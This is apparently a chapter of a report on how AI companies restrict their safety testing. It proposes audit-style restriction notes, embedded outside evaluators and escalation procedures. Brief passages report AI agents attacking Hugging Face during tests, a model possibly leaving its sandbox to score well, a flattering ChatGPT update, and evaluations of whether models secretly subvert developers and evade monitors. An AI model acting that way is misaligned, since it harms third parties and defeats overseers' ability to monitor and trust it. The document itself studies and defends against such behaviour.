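The problem is that Microsoft decided for itself that this trial didn't need the board. An exemption for small trials is reasonable if the rules state the maximum number of users and name the person who can grant it. Small trials are a normal way to learn how a product behaves, and a company would run fewer of them if it had to convene a board for each one. The stage-by-stage reviews in OpenAI's November 2026 procedure would cover a trial like Microsoft's, because even a few members of the public clearly count as external users.

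### Computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of its computing power to Superalignment, a new team meant to work out how to control AI systems more intelligent than people. Half a dozen people told Kahn (2024, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*) that the team never received anything close to that. It had to rely on the ordinary quarterly budget, and senior managers routinely refused its requests for extra chips between budgets. A later New Yorker estimate, cited by Tech Brew, put the team's share at 1–2%, on the company's oldest hardware.

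OpenAI did not answer Kahn's questions. When Jan Leike, one of the team's two leaders, resigned and complained publicly about struggling for computing power, Altman and Greg Brockman thanked him and wrote that safety work had to keep pace with each new model. They emphasized testing models under development more than theories about future ones. That preference is defensible, but it doesn't explain why the company had promised the chips.

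The promise was also badly worded. OpenAI pledged "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years", and one of Kahn's sources said nobody told the team whether this meant 20% every year, 5% every year, or very little until the fourth year. Even under the most generous reading, the team's share of OpenAI's total compute would have shrunk as the company grew. If OpenAI's compute had doubled each year, a fifth of the 2023 amount would have been 2.5% of the total by 2026.

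Leadership usually cites scarcity when it refuses chips to a safety team, and chips were scarce in 2023. Comparing how often leadership refuses the safety team with how often it refuses other teams would test that explanation, but Kahn's sources did not provide the comparison. Most of them said the problem grew worse after Altman's brief dismissal, when the team's other leader, Ilya Sutskever, stopped working at the company. One said it had existed from the start. If the majority is right, the team's share of chips depended partly on having a powerful advocate, which scarcity would not explain.

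Superalignment did research and was not responsible for testing particular products, so the refusals deprived OpenAI of methods it might have developed later. An evaluations team whose requests were refused would have to run fewer tests. OpenAI's 2025 framework doesn't specify how much computing power testing should get, so a team that thinks its share is too small can't cite a published figure.

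### Subjects that staff may not study

Some of the most detailed testimony about subjects that companies forbid their researchers to study comes from people who worked on virtual-reality headsets at Meta. Their job was to find out how the product harmed its users, which resembles the job of an AI safety team. *Statement of Cayce Savage* (2025), written for a US Senate subcommittee, describes how Savage, a former Meta researcher, was told not to investigate what kinds of harm children were suffering in virtual reality. Savage had seen and heard about bullying, sexual propositions and worse, but could not tell the senators what percentage of children were affected because Meta had not allowed the research.

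Another former researcher, Jason Sattizahn, described a similar cut at Meta. In his survey, reported in *Written Statement of Jason Sattizahn* (2025), 44% of headset users reported some kind of harm, including rudeness, in the previous three weeks, and women were more likely than men to say that it had caused them stress. Sattizahn testified that Meta then removed the questions about emotional harm because it considered the answers too risky to know. A letter quoted by the Office of Senator Blackburn refers to guidance that barred researchers from asking teenagers questions that might lead them to talk about dieting or body image.

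Meta disputes this. According to *Questions for the Record for Cayce Savage* (Savage, 2025), the company said that it had no blanket ban on research about children under 13, that lawyers only gave advice, and that research leaders chose the studies. It also said it had approved nearly 180 studies of safety and well-being in virtual reality since 2022. Savage answered that lawyers had explicitly rejected studies, and that approval didn't mean a study took place, citing a project on checking users' ages that Meta approved and then dropped.

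Privacy law gives Meta a partial defence. Companies need a parent's consent to collect personal information from young children, and Meta cited these laws when researchers accused it of having them erase evidence from a study in Germany. Savage replied that the researchers had been interviewing a child's mother, who had consented. Whoever is right about Germany, children's privacy can't explain removing questions about adult women's distress.

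Extra runs on other subjects can't fill such a gap, because a model's answers about viruses don't show how likely it is to attack a computer network. A team that has made no runs on a subject has *n* = 0, and any number raised to the power of zero is 1. The chance of seeing no failures is therefore 100% whatever the failure rate, so the upper bound on that rate is also 100%. Likewise, Meta's 180 studies provide no evidence about harm to children unless some of them examined it.

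In April 2025, an update made ChatGPT so flattering that OpenAI withdrew it within days. The company later acknowledged that none of the evaluations it used to approve releases had measured flattery. Some testers had felt that something was off, but the update scored well on those evaluations.

### Monitoring during tests

Testing a model for a dangerous ability can itself do damage, as OpenAI learned when its agents attacked Hugging Face, so someone has to watch the test while it runs. If leadership moves those people to other work and the logs aren't read until later, the team may miss damage as it happens. It also loses information, because a final score doesn't show whether a model left its sandbox to get the right answer. Skipping live monitoring is fine if the model is too weak to do damage, but that judgment should be written down before the test, because almost everyone will think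 it was right after a test without incident.

Sometimes the safest choice is to stop testing. After disclosing breaches of its own on 30 July 2026, Anthropic said it had stopped testing its models on cybersecurity problems, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). This removed a whole subject from testing, but for a good reason, since the company had just learned that its tests could hurt other people. While such a pause lasts, the company learns less about what its models can do in that subject. The pause becomes a restriction if the company meanwhile releases a stronger model and has to make claims about cybersecurity that it hasn't tested, so whoever orders the pause should also say which releases have to wait.

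### Contact with outsiders, and what staff may write

Safety staff sometimes need to ask a virologist, or a tester at another company, whether a result is alarming. Executives have good reasons to control these conversations, the same ones they have for limiting what outside evaluators may see. For example, a description of how to get past a safeguard is dangerous if it reaches someone who would misuse it. But a rule that also forbids staff from saying the company has tested too little protects the company's reputation as well as the public, because that opinion is embarrassing rather than dangerous.

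OpenAI had such a rule until 2024. Kahn reports that departing employees had to sign agreements under which they could lose shares they had already earned if they criticised the company or revealed that the agreement existed. Altman said he hadn't known about this provision and was embarrassed by it, that OpenAI had never taken anyone's shares under it, and that the company was changing the paperwork. Even so, Kahn's sources on computing power spoke anonymously, partly because they feared for their shares, which makes their account harder to check.

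Leadership can also let a team finish its work and then control what the report contains. Sattizahn testified that Meta softened or deleted findings and required reports to present the harm as an industry-wide problem. In October 2025 a D.C. Superior Court judge examined four documents in which Meta researchers passed on advice from the company's lawyers. According to the court's *Order Granting the District’s Opposed Motion for an Order Finding No Privilege*, the lawyers had told researchers to "remove", "block" or "limit" research about teenagers while Meta was facing lawsuits on the subject. The judge refused to keep the documents confidential because there was probable cause to believe that Meta had used the advice to obscure its liability, but expressly did not decide whether Meta had done so.

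Meta disagreed with the ruling and said that "no research findings were deleted or destroyed", according to Engadget's *Meta lawyers tried to block internal research showing teen harm, judge rules*. Other courts have since gone both ways:

- In June 2026 a federal magistrate judge rejected the same argument in related litigation and kept employees' exchanges with lawyers about altering a slide deck confidential, as Daily Journal's *Judge rejects bid to pierce Meta privilege claims in social media MDL* (2026) reports.
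- In July the D.C. Court of Appeals declined to overturn the October order. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), which had supported Meta, notes that the court found no "clear and indisputable error", which is some way short of saying that the judge was right.
- In August another federal judge refused to let Meta broadly block a former researcher's testimony that lawyers had interfered with his work, but wondered whether it was relevant to the case. Daily Journal's *Meta judge draws line between legal, business advice in privilege fight* (2026) covers that decision.

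Lawyers can properly edit a report to remove a child's name or to stop a researcher from claiming more than the data support. An AI company also has to take out instructions that would help someone make a weapon. The simplest protection against improper edits is to keep the original report, record who made each change and why, and give the original to the people who decide on the release.

Publishing safety results late or not at all is a milder restriction, because the decision-makers may still have seen all of them. OpenAI launched its Deep Research tool in February 2025 before the tool's safety report appeared, according to Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*. xAI released Grok 4 that July without publishing any safety tests and did not answer questions from Fortune (2025) about whether a report existed. It published a short report in August. By then the public had been using the model for weeks,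 and outsiders had lost the chance to point out missing tests before the launch.

### Moving the pass mark

Suppose a company has decided to release a model if 3,000 runs produce no failures, and one run fails. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate rises from 0.1% to about 0.16%. An executive calls the failure a fluke and asks the team to repeat the test without changing the model. If the true failure rate is 1 in 1,000, another 3,000 runs have only a 5% chance of producing no failures, but 300 runs have a 74% chance. A company that keeps repeating the shorter test will probably soon get a result with no failures, even though the model hasn't changed.

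Thresholds sometimes need to change because a test turns out to be broken or much too easy. A change is suspicious when people look for faults in the test only after a bad score. A company can guard against this by judging the current model against both the old and new thresholds and reporting both results, so that anyone can see whether the change affected the release.

Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that OpenAI openly changed its rules in April 2025 and stopped treating mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. Under the old rules, persuasion was the only one of four categories in which GPT-4o had scored above "low". OpenAI said it would address manipulation through its terms of use, including limits on political campaigning, and by monitoring for misuse. The change applied to all future models, so it wasn't a way to release one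 that had failed. But it meant that a later model could become far more persuasive without reaching any threshold that would delay its release.

The same revision allows OpenAI to adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. The company promised to announce any adjustment, so the public would know if the standard was lowered. But a safety team still can't be sure which standard its model will have to meet a few months later.

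### Breaking up the team

OpenAI disbanded its Superalignment team in May 2024, after both of the team's leaders had resigned, and reassigned its roughly 25 members. The company folded the team's work into its wider research, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by Goldman (2024). As with the later dispute over the Preparedness team, readers can't tell from such an announcement how much work has stopped. A list of who was responsible for each of the team's duties before and after the change would show which duties no longer have anyone assigned to them, even if the people who used to do them still work at the company.

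xAI had little to break up. For most of 2025 its AI safety team consisted of two or three people, when OpenAI and other competitors had dozens, according to former employees who spoke to Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin, in *Elon Musk’s xAI mission tried to boost users*. Three senior staff responsible for product safety, AI safety and the model's behaviour announced in early December that they were leaving. Over 11 days around the new year, xAI's chatbot Grok produced an estimated 3 million sexualised images, about 23,000 of which appeared to show children. The estimate comes from a campaign group, the Center for Countering Digital Hate.

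A bigger team might not have prevented this, because safety staff at X, the social network that offered Grok's image tools, had repeatedly warned managers that the tools could produce illegal images, and the company had deliberately relaxed its rules on sexual material. Musk and xAI did not answer the journalists' detailed questions, but Musk said elsewhere that he knew of no naked images of minors made by Grok and that xAI fixes such faults immediately. The company then began advertising for more safety staff.

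In February 2026 Musk reorganised xAI into four areas, which Bloomberg's *Musk Restructures xAI’s Teams After Co-Founders Depart* (2026) lists as the chatbot and voice, coding, video, and a software project called Macrohard. None was devoted to safety. A former employee told The Verge there was "zero safety whatsoever", according to The Decoder's *xAI's founder exodus reportedly tied to safety concerns*, while Musk said the restructuring was meant to make the company faster.

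Musk has also defended having no separate safety team. According to *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk*, by the blogger thezvi, Musk thinks safety teams are powerless and exist to reassure outsiders, and that safety is everyone's job at xAI. He has a point about powerless teams, but the obvious remedy is to give them some power. Schuett's warning about splitting responsibility also applies even more when everyone is responsible for a task.

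In a lawsuit filed in June 2026, former xAI engineer Devin Kim describes Musk's role differently. Kim says that Musk expected proper safety testing but that Kim's supervisor, co-founder Jimmy Ba, ignored those directions. According to Reuters' *Musk's xAI accused of illegally firing engineer who raised safety concerns* (2026), Kim says Ba fired him in September 2025, just before he was due to give company leaders a presentation on safety. xAI and SpaceX did not immediately comment. These are one side's allegations. If they are true, xAI lost both the engineer and his presentation, and its leaders may not have known what the presentation would have told them.

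### A test plan fixed in advance

Most of these disputes are hard to judge because nobody outside the company knows which tests the team had planned. Drug trials had the same problem, because researchers could quietly drop an unwelcome result. Since 2005, leading medical journals have refused to publish a trial unless the researchers registered it before enrolling patients. An AI company can do something similar by having the head of testing sign and date a test plan before the final model arrives, and preferably before anyone announces a launch date.

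The example below is for one test, of whether a model's safeguards stop it from answering dangerous questions about biology.

| What the plan fixes | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Conclusion | The safeguards fail on fewer than 1 in 1,000 attempts |
| Model versions | The release candidate, plus a version without safeguards, both delivered by 2 March |
| Runs | 3,000 independent attempts, each with a different question |
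| Time and people | Four testers for three weeks, then one week for reviewers to read the results |
| Computing power | A stated number of chip-hours, reserved from 2 March |
| Subjects left out | Chemical weapons; the company will make no claim about them |
| Monitoring | One person watches live and can stop the test on suspicion |
| Outside contact | Two named biologists may see the questions and answers |
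| Pass mark | No failures; after a failure, engineers fix the safeguards and the team starts again with new questions |
| Report | The original goes to the Safety Advisory Group and the board committee; a public version appears on release day |

Allowing no failures is a strict standard. A model that fails once in 10,000 attempts is ten times better than the plan requires, but it still has a 26% chance of failing at least once in 3,000. Executives can reasonably object to that, and the plan can offer them a longer test instead, but they must choose before they see any results. About 4,750 runs with no more than one failure support the same conclusion.

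The plan also needs a record of changes. Anyone who wants to cut a test enters their name, the date and the reason, and the testers add how the cut affects the conclusion. If an executive reduces the 3,000 runs to 300 because a competitor has just launched, the record includes that reason and the conclusion changes from "fewer than 1 in 1,000" to "fewer than 1 in 100". The executive may still be right to launch, but the people approving the release will know they are relying on the weaker claim.

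Executives can get around this by pressing for a weak plan at the start, so that they don't have to cut it later. The board committee should therefore receive the plan on the day the head of testing signs it, along with the plan for the previous model. If the previous plan had 3,000 runs and a section on chemical weapons, and the new one has 300 runs and no such section, the directors can ask why before testing begins.

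## Reporting what could not be tested

A signed test plan with a record of changes helps people inside the company, but readers of the published safety report also need to know which tests leadership cut and which conclusions are weaker as a result. Financial auditors face the same kind of restriction when a company withholds its records. They call this a scope limitation, meaning they can't obtain the evidence needed for a conclusion, and their standards specify how to handle it.

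### What an auditor does without the evidence

Suppose a furniture maker holds a tenth of its assets as stock in a foreign warehouse, and its managers won't let the auditor count it. Under ISA 705, the international standard for audit opinions that fall short of full approval, the auditor "shall request that management remove the limitation". If the managers still refuse, the auditor "shall communicate the matter to those charged with governance", usually the board, and look for evidence elsewhere, such as in shipping records. The auditor has a limitation to report only if that evidence isn't enough to support a conclusion about the stock.

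If nothing else works, the auditor judges how much of the accounts the gap could affect. A wrong stock figure would be serious but would leave most of the accounts intact, so the auditor gives a qualified opinion, approving the accounts "except for the possible effects" of the uncounted stock and explaining the exception directly below. If the managers had also withheld the bank records, the possible errors would be too widespread for a single exception to cover. The auditor must then resign if that is practicable and legal, and otherwise disclaim an opinion, which means declining to give one. An auditor who disclaims an opinion can't approve individual figures in the same report either, so the company can't quote approval of any part of its accounts.

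AS 3105, the American auditing standard for listed companies, is stricter when the client causes the gap in evidence. If the client significantly restricts the audit, "ordinarily the auditor should disclaim an opinion". A flood can prevent an inventory count just as a chief executive's refusal can, but the refusal also gives the auditor reason to wonder what else is missing.

An auditor who resigns from a British listed company must write a statement of reasons, which the company normally has to send to its shareholders. An American company must announce an auditor's departure within four business days and disclose any recent disagreement over "auditing scope or procedure". In October 2024 the accounting firm EY resigned as auditor of Super Micro Computer, which makes servers for AI, because it could no longer rely on what the company's managers and audit committee told it. The company's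 shares fell by about a third in a day. A committee set up by its board later found no evidence of misconduct, and a new auditor approved the accounts in February 2025. A public resignation gets attention, but it can badly hurt a company before anyone knows whether it did anything wrong.

The US Securities and Exchange Commission generally won't accept accounts if limits on the audit's scope led the auditor to qualify or disclaim the opinion, so managers have a strong reason to give auditors the access they need. No regulator rejects an AI safety report because testing was restricted. An AI company that copies the auditor's procedure will therefore get a more honest report, but its safety team won't gain the auditor's bargaining power.

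### The restriction note

A restriction note is a short statement in a model's safety report that a decision by leadership left testers without enough evidence for a planned conclusion. It records what the testers planned, what they did, who decided on the change, the reason that person gave, and which conclusions the evidence can't support. The head of testing writes the note, and executives can add a reply but can't edit it, just as a company's managers can dispute an audit opinion without rewriting it.

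The note belongs beside the conclusion it affects, where an auditor would put it, not in an appendix. The entry on conclusions is the most useful to readers, because few of them could work out what a shorter test means for a model's safety. The note should quote the decision-maker's reason, since an annoyed tester might paraphrase it unfairly. The board's copy should name the decision-maker, but the public copy can give a job title instead and leave out anything that would help an attacker.

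Executives might come to treat the note as permission to restrict whatever they like, as long as they disclose it. The American auditing rule suggests that when leadership causes the gap, the company should have to drop its conclusion or state a weaker one, rather than keep the original claim and add a caveat. Too many notes would also make the important ones easy to miss, so a test that failed for ordinary technical reasons should go under the report's general limitations.

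Unlike an audit firm, a safety team also can't resign from one product and keep its other clients. The Institute of Internal Auditors' standards are better suited to employees. They count both restricted access to people and data and a shortage of resources as possible scope limitations. Internal auditors first try to resolve a limitation with management, and if that fails, the head of internal audit must take it to the board. A head of testing could follow the same steps and attach the draft note.

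### A completed example

Suppose a company has adopted the biology test plan from the previous section, with both versions of the model due on 2 March and the release set for 30 March. Training then runs two weeks late, but the company keeps its release date.

| Entry | Completed note |
|---|---|
| Planned | 3,000 independent attempts to get dangerous biology answers from the release candidate, and tests of a version without safeguards |
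| Done | The release candidate arrived on 16 March; testers made 900 attempts and saw no failures; the version without safeguards never arrived |
| Who decided | The head of research, on 12 March |
| Reason given | "A competitor launches this month, and our last model passed the same tests" |
| Conclusion now weaker | The safeguards fail on fewer than 1 in 300 attempts; the plan was to show fewer than 1 in 1,000 |
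| Conclusion withdrawn | What the model could help someone do if they got past the safeguards |
| What would restore both | 2,100 more attempts without a failure, and two weeks with the version without safeguards |
| Reply from the head of research | The company will watch biology questions closely for the first month |

The 900 attempts still put an upper bound of about 0.33% (3 divided by 900) on how often the safeguards fail. Because one version is missing, the testers can't say anything about the model's underlying ability, which is the more serious gap. A company that calls a model's biological risk low normally means that the safeguards rarely fail and that the model wouldn't be much help if they did. Here the company has weak evidence for the first claim and none for the second, so the report can't call the risk low.

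The note also lets readers check the company's decision. The head of research's reason, that the last model passed, is a poor one if the new model knows far more biology. If the company's safety framework requires the withdrawn conclusion before release, readers can compare the two documents and see that the company has broken its own rule.

### What published safety reports disclose

Recent reports contain parts of such a note. Anthropic's system card for Fable 5.1 called the result of its influence-campaign test inconclusive and explained why. Leadership hadn't restricted that test, but readers can see from the explanation what they can't conclude. METR (2025), an outside reviewer, judged that Anthropic's redactions to a report on the risk of sabotage by its models were justified on balance, and that the public version marked them accurately.

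In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), which covers another Anthropic report, METR tries to mark each place where it relied on evidence that the public can't see, including test suites for AI research, internal monitoring for signs of faster progress, and a staff survey. METR adds that it did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave this evidence out. Without that statement, readers might assume that METR had approved the omission.

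METR disclosed a larger gap in its investigation of the attack on Hugging Face. The investigators couldn't question the main model involved, because OpenAI had deactivated it and said that its own researchers couldn't use it either. Readers therefore know that the explanation of the model's behaviour rests on records, not new experiments. OpenAI did invite the investigators back twice when their original two days on site left some data missing.

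Published reports rarely state which tests the team had planned or who cut them. The public learned from employees who talked to a newspaper that OpenAI had tested GPT-4o in a week. A restriction note would have disclosed this in the company's report, alongside the team's opinion that a week had been enough.

### Embedded evaluators and the White House Accord

Outside testers often see a model shortly before its launch and leave when their tests are done. An embedded evaluator is an outside specialist who works inside an AI company, has access to its internal systems, and publishes findings. The idea spread quickly after the Hugging Face attack. Anthropic promised to admit such evaluators, and on 12 September 2026 Sam Altman promised them "employee-like access" at OpenAI. Ten days later, *OpenAI will let outside groups test its models during training* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI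 had named no partner and set no terms.

Six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a non-binding pledge, with President Trump at the end of September. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that it covers internal controls, audits and board oversight. Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes four layers. A company controls and monitors its models, an internal team checks that the controls work, an independent auditor or evaluator checks them again, and an independent board committee receives reports from both. Arndorfer and Minto proposed much the same for banks, with outsiders as a fourth line of defence.

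Under the accord, each company picks its own evaluators and negotiates what they may see and publish, with no common auditor or prescribed method. An evaluator's independence therefore depends heavily on its contract. Under American law, the board's audit committee, not the chief executive, hires a listed company's auditor. AI companies could have their board safety committees choose evaluators in the same way.

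### The pilot at OpenAI

METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI models that may be untrustworthy, tried out an embedded evaluation at OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August 2026. Reuters reports that each sent one researcher. The researchers could examine internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff. Someone accompanied them on site, and their OpenAI computers never left the building. They found several flaws in the company's monitoring of its AI agents.

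OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary on 22 October, more than two months after the work ended. OpenAI had the right to redact sensitive information from the summary, and unlike in some earlier evaluations, METR and Redwood could not independently disclose the redactions. According to The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, METR said that OpenAI had redacted some findings. But a reader can't tell whether the redacted findings were harmless details or the most alarming part. An auditor's qualified opinion would have to explain that.

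OpenAI told the two organisations that it had fixed every flaw affecting the safeguards on its live systems, but they hadn't verified this. The review also covered the monitoring system only as it stood on or before 21 July. OpenAI was expanding the system during the review, so the summary is better evidence about July than about October.

Still, two people needed only three weeks to find flaws that OpenAI had left in place. METR's *Updates* lists a similar exercise at Anthropic, published in March 2026, in which one METR employee found several new weaknesses, also in three weeks.

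### Anthropic's agreement with METR

Anthropic's contract with METR goes further. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic can't veto their findings about risks, incidents or the company's practices. It can require redactions within narrowly defined categories, but METR can publicly question a redaction without revealing the redacted material.

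Anthropic and OpenAI sought significant control over what reviewers could publish. Anthropic later became more open during the negotiations, according to a person familiar with them. The day before the announcement, METR proposed its own terms, asking developers to allow private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access.

The other evaluators at Anthropic have less freedom. The company is setting up three tiers:

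| Tier | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| First | Enough for a narrow investigation | Needs Anthropic's approval |
| Second | More information | No approval needed; evaluators can publicly challenge redactions |
| Third | Similar to an employee's | Similar to the second tier |

METR is in the third tier. SecureBio, a nonprofit working on biological threats, is in the first, where it is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Starting evaluators in a low tier is sensible if they can move up, but it lets a company build goodwill with many organisations while only one can publish without permission. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude* notes that Anthropic does require evaluators to be independent, for example by holding none of its shares and taking none of its funding.

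Even METR can't see customer data, legally privileged documents or the models' architecture (their internal design). Excluding the architecture could hide a danger, because some designs may make a model's reasoning harder to follow. Anthropic's reason is the risk of leaks, which is plausible. In 2026 attackers stole one of METR's access keys for public models and later probed METR's public systems, though METR believes they reached nothing sensitive.

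"Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, pointing out that large banks have whole teams of resident examiners. Krell is right that six people will leave most of the company unexamined. They can still find important things in the part they reach, as the smaller pilots did, but they need to state clearly which part they examined.

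In November, a report by METR, an outside group, on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's model development prompted calls for regulation, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

### OpenAI's agreements with four organisations

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company's promise of "deep access", based on what each evaluation needs. The four firms have separate jobs, and thezvi collected the terms of the agreements.

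| Evaluator | What it examines | Scale | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Six people for four months | OpenAI approves which employees may discuss confidential matters |
| METR | Misbehaviour during reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns from rewards for its answers | OpenAI's largest such training run | Narrower than the survey METR had proposed |
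| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks, with about eight more intended for early 2027 | No publication of results about models OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire | What happens inside a model during training | Researchers using Goodfire's own tools | Works mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though it will publish some findings |

Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors appeared to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Von Arx argued that evaluators learn from employees what they are missing. OpenAI responded that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations, that assessors can ask to speak to people who are not on the approved list, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

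OpenAI linked the agreements to its commitments under the White House Accord. The agreements plausibly meet those commitments, since the accord calls only for an independent evaluator to check whether a company's controls work. But they fall well short of what Altman promised in September, and three safety researchers OpenAI had recently dismissed called them a retreat. The blogger thezvi thinks OpenAI chose good partners and deserves some credit for doing more than it was forced to, but points out that none of the four will check whether the company follows its own safety rules. An internal audit function would check this first.

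### Apollo's terms on redaction

Apollo published its terms with OpenAI in unusual detail. OpenAI can withhold information if sharing it is technically infeasible, would create a security risk or would expose intellectual property, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. It can also redact confidential material from Apollo's reports, including the evidence behind a conclusion. OpenAI agreed not to withhold or redact anything merely because a finding is unfavourable.

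In return, Apollo can explain how a redaction affects its conclusions and readers' ability to judge them. This is close to an auditor's "except for" qualification, and better than the summer pilot, whose authors couldn't disclose redactions on their own authority. Apollo also plans to list the questions it couldn't assess.

The rule on conversations is more troubling. Apollo can't publish something it learned from an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

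OpenAI has a fair reason for this rule, because employees can be wrong or speak carelessly. Auditors don't rely on conversation alone either, but they are usually wary of management's reassurances. Under ISA 580, the standard on written statements from management, such statements "do not provide sufficient appropriate audit evidence on their own". Apollo's terms also give management a say over bad news. Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitor was switched off for a weekend, and Apollo can't find the logs. Apollo has to ask OpenAI to confirm the story, which reveals that someone told Apollo about it. OpenAI could probably guess who, since it approves the people Apollo may speak to about confidential matters. Engineers who understand this may not tell Apollo about such incidents.

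### The dispute over Apollo's access

In early December, before Apollo had published anything, its head of research, Alex Meinke, publicly complained that OpenAI had interpreted the full scope of Apollo's assessment as "one part of one model's training". Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, called this a "mischaracterization of the initial access we were intending on giving Apollo". He was also disappointed by what he saw as an attempt to influence decisions while the two sides were still talking, according to *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026).

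The part in question is reinforcement learning. Chen confirmed that it was the company's largest such run, and said that evaluators had access to its transcripts, monitors and staff, and that Apollo could ask for more. Infobae notes that neither side publicly identified a specific request that OpenAI had refused. OpenAI also didn't specify which part of Meinke's statement was wrong.

Both accounts can be true, because the largest training run is only one part of one model's training. The important question is whether records of that run could support the four claims Apollo had agreed to assess.

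| Claim | Evidence needed | What one run could show |
|---|---|---|
| Training did not encourage models to subvert their developers' control | Rewards and reasoning from training | An answer for that run |
| Strong tests do not provoke subversion | Models that Apollo can test itself | An answer for that model, if Apollo can query it |
| Models have not attempted subversion in internal use | Records of employees using the models | Nothing |
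| Monitors would detect the reasoning behind subversion | Reasoning and monitoring records from training and use | Part of an answer |

OpenAI's announcement supports Meinke on one point, because it promised Apollo "selected public and unreleased models", in the plural, for the first stage of the work. It also gives Chen some support, because it divided the assessment into two stages, and narrow access at the start would matter less if it widened later. Nightingale argued in a memo that the access was already insufficient for the claims, and its researchers thought Apollo would probably have to report that it could not reach a conclusion.

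Chen's complaint about the timing deserves some sympathy, since companies may hesitate to admit evaluators who argue with them on social media during a negotiation. But Apollo has only four months, and if it had waited until its final report to object, it would have been too late to do the missing work.

Auditors try to prevent such disputes. Under ISA 210, which covers the terms of an audit, they must normally turn down the job if management's conditions would force them to disclaim an opinion. Apollo could do something similar by publicly reducing its four claims to those the available records support. OpenAI could avoid that by setting a date for the wider access. A restriction note would then record whether OpenAI met it, and readers wouldn't have to choose between two people's accounts of what OpenAI had intended.

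### What outsiders add to an internal team

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, distinguishes outside assessments that check how a developer ran its tests from those that use independent methods. OpenAI has described its earlier work with outside laboratories as open-ended, with each team choosing its own methods. An embedded evaluator can do both by reading the company's results and then attacking the same model in a way the company hadn't considered.

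Unlike employees, outside evaluators don't have their bonuses set by the developer's executives, and under a good contract they can publish what they find and what they were unable to see. But they still need the company's goodwill to be invited back, which may make them gentler than they should be. It helps to agree on publication terms before the work starts. The companies that participated in METR's industry-wide *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) had no right to approve its publication.

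These are good reasons to have both insiders and outsiders, but they don't justify shrinking the internal team. Outside evaluators hired for a few weeks or months don't know which odd results the engineers have stopped noticing, or which test somebody quietly dropped the year before. They learn this mostly from employees, so restricting a company's own testers also makes the outside evaluations weaker. None of the agreements described here gives an outsider the power to stop a release.

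OpenAI has resisted government-led oversight, arguing that the state lacks the expertise and that companies can stay safe by hosting evaluators like Apollo. That argument holds only if these evaluators can check the company's conduct as well as its models. The simplest way to allow this would be to give them the internal team's test plans, including every change and restriction note, and let them interview the testers in private. They could then ask why a planned test of 3,000 attempts stopped at 900, a question an employee might not feel able to ask.

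The contract should also provide for the evaluators to return and test any fixes. METR and Redwood found flaws at OpenAI but had only the company's word that it had fixed them. With a few more days on site, they could have repeated their attacks to check.

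## Escalating an objection inside the company

An outside evaluator can criticise a release but can't stop it, so a tester who thinks a model needs more work has to persuade someone inside the company who has the power to stop the release. Escalation means taking an objection to someone with more authority than the person who made the disputed decision. On the night before the Challenger launch, NASA managers heard the engineers' objection and chose not to pass it on. A written procedure makes it harder for managers to hold back an objection, because it sets in advance who hears the objection next and how long each person has to answer.

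### From the tester to the board

The tester starts by writing the objection down, on a single page if possible, stating which decision is disputed, who made it and when. An executive can answer a general worry about testing with a promise to take safety seriously, but that promise would not address a specific objection such as "on 1 June you cut the safeguard test from ten days to three". The tester also lists the conclusions the team can no longer support and what it would need to support them again.

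The tester then sets a deadline for a reply, because without one executives can usually avoid refusing the objection by leaving it unanswered until the launch. The written objection goes first to the person who decided to cut the testing, who may not have realised the consequences and can still reverse the decision without embarrassment. If that fails, the objection goes up through four levels.

| Who must answer | Time allowed | Record that remains |
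|---|---|---|
| The person who made the decision | 1 day | The objection and the reply, both dated |
| Head of safety | 1 day | A signed statement supporting the objection or explaining why not |
| Review committee | 2 days | A recommendation, with any member's dissent |
| Chief executive | 1 day | A signed decision that names the risk the company is accepting |
| Board safety committee | 3 days | Minutes and a written decision |

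These times total eight days. They are suggestions for a company that releases a model every few months, and a slower company could allow more time. A missed deadline should count as a refusal, so that the objection moves up a level without anyone's permission.

The head of safety should be able to disagree with a tester's objection but not to block it. OpenAI's head of safety, Saachi Jain, works under an executive who is also responsible for research, and a head in that position may want to avoid conflict. If the tester persists, the objection goes forward with the head's reasons for disagreeing attached, which should discourage weak objections. Anyone who made the disputed decision is also excluded from reviewing it. For example, if the chief executive set the launch date, an objection to that date goes straight from the review committee to the directors.

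A safety team whose objection is overruled has good reason to insist on a written explanation. Harrison (2018), in *Differing Views Program Improvement Project*, a review for the US nuclear regulator, lists a useful practice at the Food and Drug Administration, where a manager who decides against a recommendation has to write a memo explaining why. A chief executive can write such a memo in an hour, and will probably think harder about the reason if directors are going to read it.

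### What happens to the model in the meantime

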